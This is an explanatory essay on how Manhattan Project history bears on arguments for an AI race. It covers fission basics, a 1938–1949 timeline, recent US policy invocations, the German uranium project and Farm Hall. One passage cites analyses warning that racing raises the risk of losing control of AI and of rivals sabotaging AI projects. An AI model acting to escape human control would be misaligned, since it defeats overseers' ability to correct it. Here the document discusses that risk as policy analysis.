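# What the History of the Manhattan Project Supports in Arguments About an AI Race

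## The Manhattan Project and why people compare AI to it

The Manhattan Project was the American-led wartime programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army ran it from 1942 under General Leslie Groves, and it cost about two billion dollars. In August 1945 American aircraft dropped two of its bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Estimates of the deaths by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb.

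People often cite this history in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Some want the United States to race for more capable AI as it once raced for the bomb, while others cite the same events as a reason to stop. The history also has precedents for keeping research secret, for scientists protesting the use of their own work, and for placing a dangerous technology under an international body. Judging these arguments requires some knowledge of what happened between 1938 and 1949, and a little physics.

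### Fission, critical mass and the two bomb materials

The nucleus at the centre of an atom is a cluster of protons and neutrons. Most nuclei are very hard to break. Uranium nuclei are among the largest in nature, and a single neutron can split certain kinds of them into two smaller nuclei, a process called fission. One fission releases about fifty million times as much energy as burning one carbon atom. It also releases two or three neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. If each fission sets off more than one other, the number of fissions grows exponentially. In a bomb, about eighty doublings take less than a millionth of a second.

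A chain reaction dies out if it loses too many neutrons. Some escape through the surface of the material, and a larger lump loses a smaller share because it has less surface for its volume. The critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain the reaction, around 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235. Surrounding the sphere with a shell that reflects neutrons back inward lowers the critical mass considerably, and so does compressing the material.

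A chain reaction also loses neutrons when a nucleus absorbs them without splitting. Only about seven in a thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, which splits readily. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. A lump of natural uranium therefore cannot explode, whatever its size.

There are two ways round this. One is to separate the uranium-235 from the uranium-238. They have the same chemistry and differ in weight by little more than one per cent, so separating them takes enormous plants that sort atoms by that tiny difference. The other is to turn uranium-238 into plutonium, which splits as readily as uranium-235. A uranium-238 nucleus that absorbs a neutron becomes plutonium over the following days. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it from the uranium.

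Making plutonium by the kilogram requires a reactor, in which a chain reaction runs at a steady rate. Fission releases fast neutrons, and in natural uranium too few of them cause another fission to keep the reaction going. Slow neutrons are hundreds of times more likely to split uranium-235, so they can sustain the reaction even though only seven in a thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. A reactor that uses natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material of light atoms that slows neutrons as they bounce through it. Very pure graphite works, and so does heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons.

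Building a working reactor still left much to do before a bomb was possible. A chain reaction carried by slow neutrons is too slow for a large explosion, so a bomb relies on fast neutrons, which requires kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235 or plutonium and no moderator. A uranium bomb can use a gun barrel to fire one piece of uranium into another and form a critical mass. Plutonium from a reactor gives off stray neutrons that would start the chain reaction before the pieces had fully met, so the project's designers surrounded a plutonium sphere with explosives that rapidly crush it inward. They were unsure whether this method, called implosion, would work, so they wanted a full test first.

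### From the discovery of fission to the Soviet bomb

- December 1938: In Berlin the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner, a physicist who had fled Germany that summer, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out within weeks that the nucleus had split.
- Spring 1939: Teams in Paris and New York showed that fission releases extra neutrons, so that a chain reaction might be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, was already urging colleagues to keep such results out of print.
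- August 1939: Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely Szilard's work, which warned President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and hinted that Germany was interested. War began in Europe on 1 September, and the German army took charge of fission research that month.
- March 1940: Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. The figure was far too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a weapon.
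- October 1941: Roosevelt approved a much larger American effort after a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. The United States entered the war in December.
- September 1942: Groves took command.
- 2 December 1942: Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, a stack of graphite and uranium, at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago.
- 1943: The project built plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate uranium-235 and reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer opened the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs.
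- May and June 1945: Germany surrendered, and work on the bomb continued. The Interim Committee, a group of officials who advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the new president, Harry Truman, recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning.
- July 1945: Los Alamos tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, the test known as Trinity. In the same week Szilard and some seventy colleagues in Chicago signed a petition to Truman that urged restraint.
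- 6 and 9 August 1945: A uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb much of Nagasaki. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August.
- 1946: The United States proposed international control of atomic energy at the new United Nations, and negotiations with the Soviet Union failed.
- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan.

Only thirty-four months separate Groves's appointment from the Trinity test. Anyone who wants a government to do something difficult quickly will notice that number.

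### Who invokes the project, and for what

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security side of trade with China, and its twelve members approved the report unanimously. The report defines AGI as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, and adds the stronger claim that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch multiyear authority and money to contract with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. These measures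 would direct public money and priority to private firms rather than set up a state laboratory. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and placed their proposal in the context of a bipartisan wish to outcompete China and little appetite in Washington for regulating AI.

That same month Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, visited Oak Ridge and called for a "Manhattan Project 2", as reported in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. The Nashville public radio station WPLN quoted him as saying it was "critical, just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race." It also reported that the Department of Energy would promote nuclear power at Oak Ridge, mainly to supply AI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, stood beside Wright. He was there for an event where more than a thousand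 government scientists tried out AI companies' models. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), Wright described the event as a step in the new project. The department has since repeated the comparison, and the podcast Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes the department's post on X: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN".

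In November 2025, President Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which it credited with helping to win the war and laying a foundation for the Department of Energy and its laboratories. The order concerns AI for science. It tells the department to join federal supercomputers and scientific datasets into one platform, train AI models on them, and show the platform working on at least one scientific challenge within 270 days. This work depends on the money Congress has made available. Scientific American noted that the order set out no budget and came amid massive cuts to federal research grants.

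Other advocates of competition emphasize a different part of the project's history. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (The National Interest, 2025) attributed the project's success to talent and steady research funding, and argued that China had learned this lesson while America was forgetting it. The commission's contracts and Wright's power stations would do little to improve the supply of talent or steady research funding.

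The critics fall into two camps. Some accept that the history applies to AI and read it as a warning. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, a response to a Department of Energy post, says that wartime secrecy suppressed scientists' dissent and that the German threat that justified the work had largely gone by the time the project gathered momentum. These are factual claims about the 1940s and can be checked just as Wright's can.

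Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a more formal case against racing. They start from two assumptions that a supporter of the race has to accept: that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. On those assumptions, they argue, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy at home. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only from fear that it won't. If they are right, reassurance between rivals could be enough to stop a race. It could not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

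In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also worry about a bid for sole control. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They write that several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence are already under way, funded by large corporations. They predict that if a state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, by cyberattack or even by strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

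The other camp of critics thinks the comparison itself is misleading. In *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, a *Financial Times* column that the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* ran in Arabic, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) says the name lends today's events urgency and tragedy but is also somehow reassuring. He has two main objections. The first is that the early bombs could destroy cities but not civilisations, which became possible with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. The second is that the Manhattan Project was a model of state-run industrial policy, while AI grew out of search engines and advertising in private firms, which now depend on Wall Street for money. AI's leading figures are businesspeople with large conflicts of interest, whereas the bomb's were scientists, soldiers and officials.

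More than sixty people from government, industry, universities and think tanks discussed the same difficulty in February 2026, at the roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Manhattan Project scientists had founded the federation in November 1945. The roundtable found the comparison "informative and incomplete". Participants pointed to the private origins of AI, as Tooze does. They also noted that the effects of nuclear weapons are well understood, whereas the risks of AI are uncertain, still changing, and spread across civilian and military life.

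Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, is critical of nuclear comparisons but finds one useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier AI company, one of the firms that train the most capable models of the day, can decide almost alone to release a model that others may use to cause harm. Gibbons also observes that analysts have compared AI to fifty or more things, and that the comparison to nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed.

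### What researchers use the analogy for

Scholars have made the comparison in more detail than politicians. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw explicitly on nuclear history or institutions for lessons about governing AI. The works fall into four areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. A few of the earlier works concentrate on the 1940s, while more recent ones tend to look at later arrangements, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

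The similarities these writers cite are broad, such as the scale of the possible harm and the mix of civilian and military uses. The differences are more specific. AI is software, it develops faster, private firms lead it, compliance with an agreement would be hard to verify, and no event has alarmed the world about AI as Hiroshima did about the bomb. Hatz's central finding is that much of the analogy's use does not depend on close similarity. Nuclear strategy provides concepts, such as deterrence, that writers can use to say exactly how AI competition differs. Nuclear history provides cautionary tales, including policies that worked for uranium and would fail for software. And because officials in the 1940s seriously discussed handing atomic energy to an international body, equally bold proposals for AI are easier to raise.

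This defence of the scholarship is fair, but Hatz selected works that already drew lessons from the nuclear domain, which favours authors who think the exercise worthwhile. Her defence also does not cover the way politicians use the comparison. She grants that transferring a policy directly between the two domains would require them to be closely similar, and a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI would be such a transfer.

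### How to test an inference

An argument from the Manhattan Project to AI can fail because the event did not happen as claimed, because it did not have the claimed effect, or because AI lacks the feature that produced the effect.

Someone might argue that Groves kept the bomb secret by compartmentalisation, the rule that each worker learns only what the job requires, and that AI companies should therefore do the same. The first question is whether Groves imposed the rule as strictly as people say. The second is whether it kept the secret, and from whom, since a rule might hide a project from newspapers but not from a spy. The third is where the secret lay. If guards and fences worked because the hard part of a bomb was a factory in Tennessee, the argument holds only if AI also has something that guards can physically protect. Archives can settle most of the first question and some of the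 second. The third also requires knowledge of AI, which historians cannot be expected to supply.

The third question is narrower than whether AI resembles the bomb. AI differs from plutonium in many ways that have no bearing on whether employees gossip, but a single difference can defeat an argument if it removes the cause of the effect in question. Tooze's point about private firms, for example, could defeat a claim about what a government can order its laboratories to do, yet be irrelevant to a claim about how scientists behave when they fear a rival.

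Citing the 1946 plan only to show that a government once proposed international control requires little more than a yes to the first question, but anyone who wants to copy the programme needs a yes to all three.

The second question is hard to answer because there was only one Manhattan Project, and more archival work can't change that. Hatz cites Toby Ord, a philosopher who has studied the project for lessons about AI, who points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Hatz also cites Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who have written on the failure of international control and who raise the problem of a sample of one, along with possible biases in the surviving record. The project succeeded in three years with a huge budget, military command, strict secrecy, exceptional scientists, a world war and the fear of a German bomb. Nobody can rerun it without the secrecy, or without the fear,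 to learn which of these conditions were necessary.

A single case can prove that something is possible, and it can refute a general claim, as one successful spy disproves the claim that wartime security is airtight. Letters, minutes and memoirs can also show what people knew when they made a decision, which is evidence about causes even without a second case, though many of the memoirs were written after Hiroshima by people with reputations to protect. The closest thing to a second case is Germany, where scientists started from the same discovery, the fission of uranium, which Hahn and Strassmann had made in Berlin, but did not build a bomb. Germany also differed from the United States in money, exposure to bombing and which physicists it had driven out, so the comparison is consistent with several explanations.

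## How far Germany's atomic project got

The Americans started building the bomb because they feared that Germany would have one first. Germany did have a uranium project, which its army took charge of a month before Roosevelt's first uranium committee met, but it never became a programme to build a bomb. For most of the war, only one side was trying to build a bomb in what people now cite as a precedent for an AI race.

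### Why the fear was reasonable

Physicists outside Germany had good reason to worry. Fission had been discovered in Germany, many of these physicists had trained there and knew how able their former colleagues were, and the basic results were all in print. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939) also reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had just taken over. Einstein suggested that this was because the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German foreign ministry official, worked at the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American uranium experiments.

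The clue about German uranium in Einstein's letter was sound. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) recounts that a conference in Berlin on 29 April 1939 had recommended securing all the uranium in Germany and banning its export. The rest of the letter was cautious. Einstein thought a bomb "much less certain" than a chain reaction and supposed it might have to go by ship. He asked for little more than a go-between with the government, a supply of ore and some money for laboratories. Roosevelt ordered a committee, and the army and navy gave it 6,000 dollars for materials.

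The argument for racing came from Britain the following spring. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, reasoned that since all the theory was public, Germany might already be building the bomb. This would be hard to detect, because a plant to separate uranium-235 could be small enough to escape notice. No shelter would protect people from the weapon, so the best reply was to threaten Germany with a similar one. Separation would take several months even if all went well, so it would be too late to start once Germany had the bomb. They concluded that Britain should start at once, even if it never meant to use the bomb first.

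This argument requires only that a German bomb be possible. Frisch and Peierls admitted that perhaps nobody in Germany had thought of such a bomb, and took this as a reason to keep their paper secret. They also proposed ways to check, such as looking for German purchases of uranium and finding out what Klaus Clusius was doing. Clusius, a Munich chemist, had invented what they considered the best method of separating isotopes.

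Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass at about a pound, roughly a hundredth of the true figure for a bare sphere. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges their analysis fundamentally sound despite this error, but the error affected the case for a race. A small hidden plant could produce a pound of uranium-235 within months, whereas tens of kilograms require something like Oak Ridge, which is slow to build and hard to hide. A German surprise was therefore much less likely than they supposed. But the Allies' own bomb would take years, which made waiting for proof more dangerous.

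The MAUD Committee (1941), the group of British scientists who took up the idea, reported in July that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief". It now thought that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The only fact it reported about Germany was that the Germans had gone to great trouble to get heavy water, which the committee thought of little immediate use for weapons. Still, it warned that its own line of work would occur to "any capable physicist". It also gave a reason to continue that did not depend on Germany, which was that no nation would want to be caught without such a weapon even if the war ended first.

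By the autumn of 1941, the Allies knew that Germany had kept its uranium, had sought heavy water and had the physicists. These facts were equally consistent with a project to build a reactor and a project to build a bomb.

### Army Ordnance and its rivals, 1939 to 1942

Two groups of German academics wrote independently to their government in April 1939. A letter from Göttingen reached Abraham Esau, head of physics at the Reich Research Council, who called a conference that month. In the same week Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, and his assistant Wilhelm Groth told the War Office that nuclear physics might lead to very powerful explosives. Their letter went to Army Ordnance, which was responsible for new weapons, and then to Kurt Diebner, a physicist on its staff. Within days of the invasion of Poland, the army ordered Esau to stop his uranium work and took his uranium oxide.

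On 16 September 1939 the army brought leading nuclear physicists to Berlin for the first meeting of what became the Uranium Club. It recruited Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, to work out the theory. Heisenberg soon saw that fission could be used in a reactor, given a suitable moderator, or in an explosive, given isolated uranium-235. When the army asked him about weapons that autumn, he answered that the physics allowed a bomb but that technical and economic problems ruled one out for the next few years (Wiesenmüller, Huaccho Zavala et al., 2025, *Serpent 2 simulations of the historic Haigerloch B8 nuclear reactor of 1945*).

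The army also took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and put Diebner in charge, although the staff wanted Heisenberg. When Heisenberg took over in 1942, Diebner moved to an army site at Gottow, outside the city, and continued his own reactor experiments. Other groups in Hamburg, Heidelberg and Leipzig worked on isotope separation, heavy water and measurements. Nobody had the authority over all these groups that Groves had over the American project.

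Harteck and Groth first tried to separate uranium isotopes with a method invented by Clusius, whom Frisch and Peierls had wanted watched. In this method, the lighter and heavier molecules of a gas drift apart between a hot surface and a cold one. According to Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, it worked far less well than they had hoped on uranium hexafluoride, the only practical gas that contains uranium, and they gave it up in autumn 1941. They turned to centrifuges, which spin the gas so that heavier molecules collect at the outside, but shortages and air raids delayed the firm that built the machines. After the war Jesse Beams, the American whose design they had copied, judged that in 1945 the Germans were still far behind the point American centrifuge work had reached when it lost its funding in 1943.

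Work on reactors went better. The project had rejected graphite as a moderator, so it depended on heavy water from occupied Norway, where the world's only large plant made just ten kilograms a month at first. Early experiments used substitutes for heavy water. Harteck put about 200 kilograms of uranium oxide into a block of dry ice, and a Berlin team packed nearly seven tons of oxide between layers of paraffin. Neither came near a chain reaction. In the spring of 1942 Heisenberg and Robert Döpel, in Leipzig, filled an aluminium sphere with more than half a ton of uranium powder and 140 kilograms of heavy water, placed a neutron source at its centre, and counted more neutrons coming out than the source supplied. They estimated that ten tons of uranium metal and five tons of heavy water would sustain a chain reaction. In June hydrogen formed inside the sphere and exploded, and they lost all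 the uranium and heavy water in it.

Fermi's team in Chicago got its first net gain in neutrons within weeks of the Leipzig result. If the race was ever close, it was then, and only in reactor physics. Fermi already had 32 tons of graphite.

By this time the German army had lost interest. Walker (2024) explains in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* that uranium research had low priority during Germany's quick early victories, when the country seemed to need no powerful new weapons. Then the advance stalled outside Moscow. On 5 December 1941 the army's head of research told the institutes that their work was justified only "if a certainty exists of attaining an application in the foreseeable future". Eleven days later a conference decided to cut the army's funding sharply and return the project to the Reich Research Council, and therefore to Esau.

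Army Ordnance summed up the work in a long report for a review in February 1942. Popp and colleagues noticed that the introduction and conclusion praise plutonium (element 94) as an explosive, but the technical chapters, which draw on 140 secret reports, contain no work on it. The chapters also omit the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, which makes a bomb explode. Whoever wrote the introduction knew that plutonium mattered, but nobody had followed it up in the twenty months since physicists had learned of it.

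In June 1942 Heisenberg briefed senior officers and Albert Speer, the munitions minister, on military uses of fission. He advised that Germany could not make a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. The physicists estimated that it would take at least three to five years with the resources they had, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Heimlich aufgezeichnete Unterhaltungen deutscher Kernphysiker auf Farm Hall*. Speer approved some building work, including a bunker in Berlin for a large reactor, and turned to the V-2 rocket instead. Three months earlier Roosevelt had approved handing the American project to the army and written that time was "very much of the essence".

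### The last reactor, at Haigerloch

Research continued for almost three more years, with little support and frequent moves to escape air raids. Diebner had the better reactor design. Like Fermi in Chicago, he spread lumps of uranium through the moderator instead of stacking it in layers. In late 1943 he hung 240 cubes of uranium in heavy water and measured 6 per cent more neutrons than his source put in, the best German result up to then. Heisenberg's group still kept building with plates. Walther Gerlach, the Munich physicist who took over the administration in January 1944, let both groups continue separately. *New Neutronics Analysis of Heisenberg’s B-VIII Reactor* (2022) puts the 1944 split of the fuel at 664 cubes for Heisenberg and 470 for Diebner.

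Heisenberg finally adopted the cubes for the last experiment, in a rock cellar at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany. Between February and April 1945 the team hung 664 five-centimetre cubes, about 1.5 tons of uranium, on 78 wires inside a metal tank a little over a metre wide. They filled the tank with about 1.5 tons of heavy water. Graphite 40 centimetres thick surrounded it to reflect escaping neutrons. The reactor multiplied the neutrons from its source by a factor of 6.7, more than any earlier German reactor, but did not sustain a chain reaction.

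Physicists measure how close such a device came to working by k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At k = 1 the reaction sustains itself. Below that, each neutron from the source starts a chain that dies out, and the total is roughly 1 + k + k² + k³ + …, or 1/(1 − k). A multiplication of 6.7 therefore means a k of about 0.85. Wiesenmüller and colleagues simulated the reactor with modern methods and got 0.952, in line with two other recent simulations and well above the measured figure. They also found that the same uranium would have sustained a reaction in a tank 35 per cent wider, but filling that tank would have taken almost two and a half times the heavy water the team had. On this calculation the team was short of heavy water, not uranium, so Diebner's cubes would probably not have made the reaction self-sustaining.

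American troops captured Haigerloch on 23 April 1945. A working reactor there would have matched what Fermi had achieved twenty-eight months earlier. It might also have endangered its builders. None of the German reactors had control rods, because Heisenberg wrongly believed that a reactor would stabilize by itself at about 800 °C. At Haigerloch the only safeguard was a block of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to throw in if the reaction got out of control.

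The German project cost an estimated 10 million marks, or 4 million dollars at the 1940 exchange rate, which is 1/500 of what the Americans spent. Popp and colleagues estimate that two billion marks was about as large a burden on the German economy as two billion dollars was on the American one, which would make the ratio 1/200. Electricity for a single plant at Oak Ridge cost nearly 8 million dollars. The American workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944. The German project was spread across institute laboratories that bought materials from industry, and Heisenberg said after the war that he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" in 1942 to ask for 120,000 men.

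| | Germany | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | about 10 million marks (4 million dollars) | about 2 billion dollars |
| First net gain in neutrons | spring 1942 | summer 1942 |
| First self-sustaining reaction | none | 2 December 1942 |
| Uranium in that reactor, or in the last attempt | 1.5 tons of metal | 46 tons, mostly oxide |
| Uranium metal | 13.7 tons made in the whole war | 100 tons in one reactor at Oak Ridge |
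| Heavy water | about 1.5 tons at Haigerloch | about 30 tons made by the end of 1945 |

### What Heisenberg understood

Historians and physicists still argue about whether Heisenberg knew how a bomb works. Walker holds that by the summer of 1942 Heisenberg had shown no comprehensive grasp of bomb physics, but that nobody in Britain or America had one either. Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, an otherwise admiring review, rejects the claim about Britain and America. By the end of 1941 the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, the MAUD report and an American committee under the physicist Arthur Compton had together dealt with critical mass, explosive yield, triggering and the danger of a bomb going off too early. No German paper did the same. Reed has the better argument, since anyone can read the Allied documents.

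Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, drew a stronger conclusion from recordings that British intelligence made of Heisenberg and his colleagues in 1945. In *The German Uranium Project* (2000), Bethe argued that Heisenberg still did not know how to calculate the critical mass, and so could not have worked on bombs during the war. On the evening they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235, apparently assuming a bomb needed that much. Otto Hahn objected that Heisenberg had once told him a bomb needed very little. About a week later Heisenberg gave the others a better calculation, though his estimate was still inaccurate.

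Heisenberg got that far in a week, so he had the ability all along, and the evidence suggests that he had not seriously tried. Popp and colleagues find only half a page on explosives in his 42-page report on reactors, and that half page describes a reactor running out of control. Even Gottstein (2016), who defends Heisenberg, says in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* that Heisenberg refrained from working out a precise critical mass. Hahn's objection complicates this account, since it suggests that Heisenberg at some point had a much smaller figure in mind. But a minister could not have acted on a figure mentioned in conversation, and nobody gave the German government a paper it could act on.

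Frisch and Peierls persuaded officials that a bomb was feasible using an estimate of the critical mass that was too low. If Heisenberg really did believe a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, his error would have discouraged anyone who asked him about building one.

### The Farm Hall story

The recordings come from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists in the summer of 1945, with microphones hidden in the walls. Nine of the ten had worked on uranium. The opening chapter of Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* follows their talk after the BBC reported the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. At first they did not believe it, and Heisenberg attributed the report to "some dilettante in America". After the nine o'clock news removed all doubt, they argued about whether they could have done the same. Weizsäcker then turned to whether they had wanted to, and said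 they had not built a bomb because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle".

Hahn replied at once that he did not believe that, though he was thankful they had failed. Erich Bagge told Diebner that it might be true of Weizsäcker but was absurd as a claim about all of them. Heisenberg said that at the bottom of his heart he had been glad to be working on a reactor and not a bomb, but that they might have succeeded if they had cared about nothing except a victory for Hitler. Atomic Archive's *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall* also records a plainer explanation from Horst Korsching, who said that cooperation on the American scale would have been impossible in Germany, where "each one said that the other was unimportant". Gerlach, who had been in charge, shouted at him not to contradict.

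The group then signed a statement that by the end of 1941 they had found a reactor possible and Germany's technical resources inadequate for a bomb. It mentioned no moral objection. The story that they had acted on principle spread later, helped by Robert Jungk's popular 1950s book *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns* and by the scientists' own recollections. As part of that story, Heisenberg and Weizsäcker presented their September 1941 visit to the physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen as an attempt to forestall nuclear weapons on all sides. Reed doubts that this could have worked even if it were true. Allied scientists who heard from Bohr that Germany was not building a bomb would probably have taken it for disinformation and worked harder.

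The scientists' conduct before 1945 counts against the claim that they held back for moral reasons. Harteck wrote to the War Office about explosives unprompted, and Weizsäcker proposed a new element as bomb material in 1940. But no physicist in the project volunteered a theory of the bomb, which ought to have been an irresistible problem, and Heisenberg helped block a plan to bring a captured particle accelerator from Copenhagen to Germany. Popp and colleagues wonder whether some of the physicists were keeping their distance from a brutal regime, and conclude that nobody will ever know. In Gottstein's version, Heisenberg was relieved that the cost of a bomb spared him a decision, which would mean that his conscience was never tested. This version fits both what Heisenberg did and what he said at Farm Hall.

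### Whether Germany could have built a bomb

Popp and colleagues estimated whether wartime Germany could have built a bomb in time. They took the costs, labour and time a bomb requires from the Manhattan Project. The V-2 programme was their upper limit on what Germany could put into one weapon: two billion marks and some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and other forced labourers, a third of whom died. They set the deadline at the Allied invasion of Normandy in June 1944, or the end of that year at the latest, because later bombs would not have changed the course of the war. They assumed that nothing went badly wrong, so their result is a best case.

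Even so, a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, and Heisenberg's advice to Speer about uranium was correct. Oak Ridge cost about 1.2 billion dollars, one and a half times the cost of the V-2 at the 1940 exchange rate, and by the end of the war it was using almost 1 per cent of all American electricity. Germany generated less than a third as much power as the United States, and a site that size would have been an easy target for bombers. Even with its advantages, Oak Ridge had produced only enough uranium-235 for one bomb by mid-August 1945.

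Plutonium was cheaper. Hanford cost about 390 million dollars to the end of 1945, roughly half as much as the V-2 program. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms. A 100-megawatt German reactor would have produced that much in eighty days. Reactors like those the Germans were trying to build would have made plutonium far too slowly. The first American heavy-water reactor held over six tons of heavy water, four times as much as the German reactor at Haigerloch, but ran at only 0.3 megawatts and would have needed about seventy years.

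Germany would have had to multiply its output of heavy water and uranium metal many times over. It would also have needed plants to extract plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel, probably in rock caverns to protect them from bombing. Before any of that, chemists would have needed traces of plutonium to study, and until a reactor was running, these could come only from a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Germany had no cyclotron of useful size until shortly before the end of the war, although the captured one in Copenhagen would have been adequate. The only German advantage the study identifies is experience with shaped explosive charges, which might have helped with implosion.

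Popp and colleagues conclude that a determined, well-coordinated German effort begun by about mid-1940 might have produced a few plutonium bombs, with a very low probability of success. The date comes from counting back from the Allied invasion of Normandy. In June 1940 German physicists read an American paper showing that uranium in a reactor would turn into element 94, and anyone who knew the theory of fission could infer that this element might work in a bomb. That left four years before the invasion, while the Allies took more than five years to get from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to the Trinity test.

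The study's own account of that summer shows how unlikely such a start was. Germany had just beaten France and saw no need for a bomb. The head of Army Ordnance, a trained chemist, had killed himself in April, and his successor had no ties to science. The government would have had to commit at least half of what the V-2 later cost to an element that nobody had yet isolated and a weapon for which nobody in Germany had a theory. Popp and colleagues therefore say the German bomb programme never started, so it did not fail. Walker is more lenient and thinks that whether Germany tried depends on what "try" means. He grants that the state never attempted the industrial effort, but holds that the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. The missing work on plutonium and fast neutrons makes that claim hard to accept for the bomb, though it may be fair for the reactor.

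### Mistaken races, then and now

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, argues that people who believe they are in a race may be wrong. The scientists who pressed for the American bomb thought they were racing Hitler. Germany had decided against a crash programme in 1942, so the American one deterred nothing and brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. The article also cites the late 1950s, when American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and urged a rush to catch up. A 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, against about forty American ones.

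The German half of this argument holds up, but better on the cause of the American effort than on its consequences. Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project. But the MAUD Committee wanted a bomb whether or not Germany was making one, so without the fear of a German bomb, the American one might only have come later, and nobody can say how much later.

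Germany turned out to have no bomb programme, but the scientists of 1940 could not have known that, and the Bulletin article calls them "surely right" to have pushed ahead in 1942 on the intelligence they had. The feasibility study also supports them, because it found that Germany's one slim chance required a start at about the time when Frisch and Peierls were writing, and nobody in Britain could be sure that Germany had not taken it. This defence applies to the decision to start, and it weakens as evidence comes in. Some of that evidence came early, when Peierls went through the German physics journals during the war and found them reassuring.

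Americans who think China has capable AI developers are not making the simplest form of this mistake, because China does have them. In 2022 the Bulletin article could reasonably dismiss talk of an "AI gap" with China because the United States and its allies led in chips, research and talent. In December 2026 the strongest public models are still American, but the best models that anyone can download are Chinese and only some months behind. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) described a congressional report that lists Airbnb and DoorDash among the American companies adopting these models because they are cheap and work well.

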